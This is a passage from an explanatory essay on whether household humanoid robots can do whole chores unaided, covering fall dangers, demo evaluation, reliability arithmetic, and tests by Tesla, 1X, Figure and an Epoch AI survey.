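Brooks's essay also argues that a walking humanoid's legs are dangerous when it falls. People walk on springy tendons that store energy in one step and return it in the next. Today's humanoids are stiff, and when they start to tip, powerful motors pump in energy to restore their balance. If the robot recovers, its legs push the extra energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs are still accelerating and can badly injure anyone in the way.

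The danger of standing beside a humanoid robot grows much faster than its height, though small ones feel safe. If every length of a robot is multiplied by s, its mass is multiplied by s³. A robot twice as tall therefore has eight times the mass, and Brooks reckons that it needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance. The energy released in a simple fall is m · g · h, where h is the height of the centre of mass. Since h also doubles, this energy rises by s⁴, or sixteen times. A 7.5-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 45 centimetres up can release about 33 joules when it falls. A robot of the same shape at twice the height, weighing 60 kilograms, can release about 530 joules.

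Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. A reply under his essay, posted on behalf of the makers of the industrial humanoid Digit, said that new safety standards were being developed and that factories could meanwhile keep robots and workers apart. A family sharing a kitchen with its robot cannot keep that separation. Merritt (2026) notes in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO has a soft body and moves slowly. Its fingers also give way when something hits them. These features make ordinary contact gentler, but a robot 5 feet 6 inches tall can still fall on a child.

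Holson prefers what he calls centaur robots, with arms and a head on a wheeled base, because they don't fall over when the power fails. But they can't climb stairs. Marcus and Davis's requirements don't include legs, and Rosie in the cartoon moves on wheels.

### Whether hands or judgement hold robots back

For a chore that somebody has already chosen and demonstrated, handling now holds robots back more than understanding does. Physical Intelligence trained its robots separately on each of Holson's tasks, so they never had to work out what anyone wanted, and they still failed about half the time. The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks, without π0.6's earlier training in robot control. That model completed none of them and got 9 percent of the way on average, so general knowledge of pans and keys gave it almost no skill in using them. Larchenko and colleagues'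 review of failures in the BEHAVIOR simulations supports the same conclusion. Holson gives the example of making tea, where listing the steps is easy and the hard part is picking up the teapot and filling it.

Marcus and Davis therefore seem to have misjudged which ability would lag on ordinary chores. Their explanation of why robots fail has held up better. Holson warns that a robot that can turn one sock may fail with a different sock, on a different table or in different light, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Marcus and Davis likewise complain that there are never enough examples to cover an open-ended world, and this applies to handling objects as much as to judgement.

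The two abilities are also hard to separate in practice. Johansson's research shows that before people lift something, they judge by eye what it is made of and predict the force it will need, then correct the prediction by touch. A robot that mistakes crystal for plastic and squeezes too hard has misunderstood the object, but anyone counting its failures would probably attribute this one to the hand.

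## Doing whole jobs unaided in real homes

A household needs its robot to finish the chore, whatever mix of dexterity and judgement that takes. Most public evidence that robots can do this in an ordinary home comes from videos released by the robots' makers.

### How to judge a demonstration

爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese article that compares a current humanoid with Rosie, describes an earlier household robot called Klatu, which Quasar Industries of New Jersey promoted in the 1970s. Klatu was supposed to clean the house, mow the lawn and walk the dog, but it couldn't do half of what Quasar advertised.

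A video can mislead even when all its footage is genuine. The cases below come from *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, and *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI.

| What viewers may not see | What to ask | A case |
|---|---|---|
| A remote operator | Did anyone steer the robot, or stand ready to? | The Chinese firm Unitree's film of its H2-X humanoid never shows whether an operator was steering |
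| Failed takes | How many attempts were there, and how many worked? | Physical Intelligence's robots failed about half their attempts at Holson's tasks, which a film of the successes would not reveal |
| A rehearsed room | Had the robot trained in this room or with these objects? | One of those robots lined up its key without looking at the keyhole, probably because it had trained on that lock |
| Speeded-up film | How long did the chore take in real time? | Companies show bedroom tidying at up to ten times real speed |
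| Preparation | What did people do before the camera started? | People had already peeled and cut the ingredients for Zippy, a pair of cooking arms |

Long, uncut film is better evidence. Rivière and Denain single out an hour of unedited footage in which one of Figure's humanoids sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent. The footage also showed that the robot worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed.

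### Reliability over many steps

A chore is a chain of steps, and one bad step can spoil it. If a robot gets each step right with probability p, the failures are independent and it never recovers from one, its chance of finishing a chore of n steps is

P = pⁿ

A robot that performs each step of a 50-step chore with 99 percent reliability has a 61 percent chance of completing the chore. At 99.9 percent reliability per step, the chance rises to 95 percent. To finish 99 times in 100, the robot would have to get 99.98 percent of its steps right, which is about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

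The same formula shows why a single successful film is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. In January 2026 Figure released a four-minute video of a robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher in 61 separate actions (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). A robot that got each action right 95 percent of the time would complete the sequence in only about 4 percent of attempts. A film crew would still need only 23 tries on average to get a perfect take, which would fit into an afternoon. The film doesn't show how many takes Figure needed, though it may have been only one.

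A robot that can recover from its mistakes is much more likely to finish a long chore. If it makes a mistake in one step out of 100 but notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it finishes the 50-step chore as often as a robot that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none.

Failures also aren't independent. A robot that can't work one family's drawer handles will fail in that home every day, even if it does well next door. Its average success rate across many homes is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do in any one of them.

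### Optimus and the competent cook

Tesla showed a prototype of its humanoid robot, Optimus, in 2022. The next morning Marcus, in *Sub-Optimal*, called the demonstration "a bit of a dud", though he granted that Tesla had built the machine quickly. He also relayed other roboticists' doubts, including one who wondered how much of the performance was autonomous and how much was teleoperated.

Marcus's main complaint was that Tesla had no plan for giving the robot judgement. He asked how it would decide what was safe and worth doing among unfamiliar objects, with people and pets coming and going, and how it would distinguish what people say from what they mean. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had argued that the company would have the most data and computing power. Marcus called this argument "a prayer—to the god of big data".

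Marcus had already proposed something closer to a test. In a May 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. He was extending a benchmark from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must make a cup of coffee in a stranger's house. The cook was one of five predictions he adapted from a list he had written with Davis, and the only one that requires a body. Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000, with Musk winning if a single system proved three of the five wrong. Others soon raised the stake to $500,000, but a week later Musk had not replied.

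The cook test is more definite than anything known from "Where's Rosie?" because it has a date and the word "arbitrary" rules out a kitchen the robot has practised in. It doesn't specify how good a competent cook must be. A robot could pass it and still be useless at laundry, and because Musk wins the bet if any three of its five tests are passed, he could win even if no robot could cook. In the same letter, Marcus argued that a domestic robot needs far more general intelligence than a driverless car, since engineers build roads to much the same pattern from town to town, while every home is different and has its own dangers.

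Tesla's later demonstrations left it unclear how much its robots could do on their own. At an event in October 2024, Optimus robots danced, served guests and chatted with them. Reporters then found that people had been operating much of this remotely, according to *テスラが人型ロボットOptimusの遠隔操作によるデモを自律動作であるかのように披露した*, an entry on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, an anonymous Japanese site that logs such controversies. For household work, Rivière and Denain found an Optimus that could pick up a trash bag, lift the lid of an outdoor bin and drop the bag in. It did this in a training warehouse, and it did not take the bag out of an indoor bin, tie it or walk anywhere with it.

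*Media Monitor* reports that Tesla had started making its first production-quality Optimus units in Fremont, California, by October 2026. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a trade site's profile of Figure's founder, reports that in November Musk called most humanoid demonstrations staged and promised an authentic one from Optimus within a month or two. That demonstration had not appeared by early December. There is no public record of Optimus doing a whole chore unaided in a customer's home, though it may be more capable than its public record shows.

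### NEO and its operators

1X started with households, opening orders for NEO in October 2025 at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. When The Wall Street Journal tried the robot, an operator was steering it. In a Polish report from July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected the first American homes to receive NEO towards the end of 2026, with operators running the robots at first. In late October, the Russian magazine article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

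It is unclear how many households now have a NEO, or which chores it does for them without an operator. 1X has shown it watering plants, but the demonstration did not appear autonomous to Rivière and Denain. NEO's new hands improve what it can physically do. When 1X presented them, Vargas (2026) observed in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot also needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

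A family that mainly wants clean dishes may not mind if a person operates the robot remotely. Rivière and Denain put a visit from a professional cleaner in the United States at $175 on average, so NEO's monthly rent is less than the price of three visits. But if 1X paid an operator $15 an hour, the rent would cover about 33 hours of work a month, little more than an hour a day, and leave nothing to pay for the robot. 1X can start the business with teleoperation, but it has to replace most of that with autonomy for a robot to work all day at that price.

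A competitor, the New York start-up Tuesday Labs, has copied the offer and is taking $200 deposits on Voxel, a two-legged home robot with the same projected price of $20,000. *Media Monitor* puts delivery in 2028 or later and reports that the hardware still needs a major redesign.

### Figure's thirty homes

Figure has published the most informative test of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. Adcock (2026), the company's founder and chief executive, posted four hours of footage on X. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent.

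According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a report from the technology desk of the Chinese company Tencent, a robot got no credit for completing part of a chore. It had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, or fold every towel and place it in the basket, and it failed if a person intervened even once for safety. Figure had collected no data in the homes, and its data for those chores did not include the toys, towels or bedding used in the evaluation. 爱范儿 adds that the evaluation was blind.

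Such scoring makes a robot look worse than its individual movements would suggest. If a robot completed the living room at the average rate of 56 percent, with 14 toys to put away and independent failures, it would be handling each toy correctly about 96 percent of the time. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), another Chinese report, describes footage of a robot that missed the last item on the floor and tried again from a different angle. That robot tidied the room in about a minute and a half, with a person handing it the basket. Another robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

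The trial was less strict about the chores. Figure chose all three and had already trained its robots on them in other places. The company called the result "zero-shot", meaning that only the homes and objects were new. Nobody asked the robots to do anything Figure had not prepared them for, though a family would soon do so.

For the trial, Figure trained two networks of the same design on the same recordings of the three chores, but one had first learned from Index, the company's large collection of recordings of human behaviour. That network reached the 56 percent, while the other managed 9 percent, as *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) also reports. More data of the right kind therefore brought a large gain in unfamiliar homes. Musk's argument would predict this, but Marcus's complaint about big data would not. None of the three chores depended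 on judging what is safe or what people really mean, so Marcus's questions about both remain open.

In November Musk suggested a small test of adaptability. A robot that had picked up an apple from a table, he said, might not find it again if someone moved the table. Five days later Adcock posted a 41-second clip in which a Figure robot did find it, and he called the robot fully autonomous in the clip. The robot put the apple back, a person moved the table, and the robot then got a new request. It could therefore search the room from scratch and didn't need to remember where the apple had been or revise a plan halfway through. The robot handled Musk's example, but that test is much easier than one in which someone wakes the sleeping guest while the robot is clearing the table.

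Adcock said in the same month that he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he would not promise it. The September results are far from that, since a robot that succeeds at 56 percent of chores would get through three independent chores in a row only about 18 percent of the time. According to Modern Robotics, nobody outside Figure has tested any of the company's home demonstrations. Adcock expects consumer sales to wait until Figure has proved its robots safe and reliable, and thinks households will probably lease them.

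### Epoch AI's survey of household robots

Rivière and Denain published their survey in February 2026, seven months before Figure's trial. They chose 14 tasks in industry, households and navigation. For each, they reviewed the available evidence on success rates, speed, cost and "transfer" (the ability to cope with new places and objects), then gave the task one of five ratings: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment or production deployment. They ran no trials of their own, so their ratings depend heavily on what companies chose to show, though they marked tasks down where a company had left something out.

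None of the six household tasks reached even pilot deployment.

| Chore | Rating | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts, 75 percent on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use with mixed clothing |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success at the first try |
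| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded and started a dishwasher; wiped counters | One robot that does the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building by elevator | Taking the bag from its bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Poured water from a can, partly onto leaves and floor | New plants and new rooms |
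| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat; made an omelet and a peanut butter sandwich | Pasta, salad and learning new recipes |

Cooking came last, which so far supports Marcus's choice of the cook as a hard test. A robot can't always fix a cooking mistake, because the food keeps cooking while it tries again. Rivière and Denain set a less demanding test than Marcus did. It required a robot to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, but no robot had attempted the full task.

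They regard transfer as the main obstacle and speed as a minor one. Although robots were two to ten times slower than people at most household tasks, a family that is out for the day can wait for its laundry. But the family won't want to retrain the robot whenever it buys new pans. Even where robots had worked in new homes, nobody had tested them on the ordinary variations of Marcus and Davis's open-ended world, such as dried food on the plates or a dishwasher that was already nearly full.

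Robots do much better without the variety found in a home, for example when a laundry can supply the same towel all day. A DYNA Robotics machine folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent were acceptable. In one 24-hour run, the company's robot folded over 850 napkins without human help and succeeded 99.4 percent of the time.

The ratings are also generous by the Rosie standard, because Rivière and Denain rated the best robot for each task. One robot folds towels for a laundry, for example, and a different one carried trash into an elevator. A general household robot has to do all six jobs itself.

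A harsher figure, an 88% failure rate on household tasks, circulated in the spring. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) took it from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the field. It closely matches the failure rate of the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner in simulated homes. If the figure comes from that result, the 2026 round had made it out of date by the autumn.

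### Gathering data inside homes

The makers have a serious reason for wanting robots in homes before they are good at housework, because work in homes can supply training data. A robot learns a task from demonstrations, and Holson told Scientific American that this usually means someone teleoperating it through the task hundreds of times. An operator steering a robot around a customer's kitchen can produce these demonstrations while doing useful work, amid clutter that a laboratory wouldn't think to arrange. Training on data from a variety of homes seems to help. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it performed nearly as well as a model that had trained in the test homes.

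Marcus objected in 2022 that this plan is circular, because people must buy the robots before the data exists, and nobody would pay $20,000 for what Tesla had shown. 1X's answer is to have operators help with what the robot can't yet do. That makes the first robots useful, but it lets a stranger see inside the home, and Mielnik reports doubts about privacy for this reason. A robot vacuum can stay on the floor, but a robot tidying a bedroom has to look into drawers, and its operator may see letters, medicines or a child getting dressed. Visitors may not know that anyone is watching. A household can reasonably ask when an operator may connect, what happens to the recordings and whether it can refuse their use in training.

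Companies can also collect training data without putting robots in customers' homes. Figure rented homes for its trial, so no family had to live with the robots. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned to walk through cluttered rooms on spoken request using only video of people. Index extends this idea, and 腾讯科技 reports Figure's claim that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording at once. These methods weaken the case that robots must enter customers' homes to learn. But the recordings may also show people's homes, so the privacy problem remains, and Figure still needed task-specific data for each of its three chores.

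Safety is harder to achieve by collecting data, because nobody wants robots to injure people in order to learn. Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure's head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure disputes the allegations, which no court has yet tried, and says it dismissed him for poor performance. Brooks's warning about falling humanoids applies whichever side is right. An operator watching through a headset can stop a robot from reaching for a hot pan, but is unlikely to react in time if the robot starts to fall towards a child.
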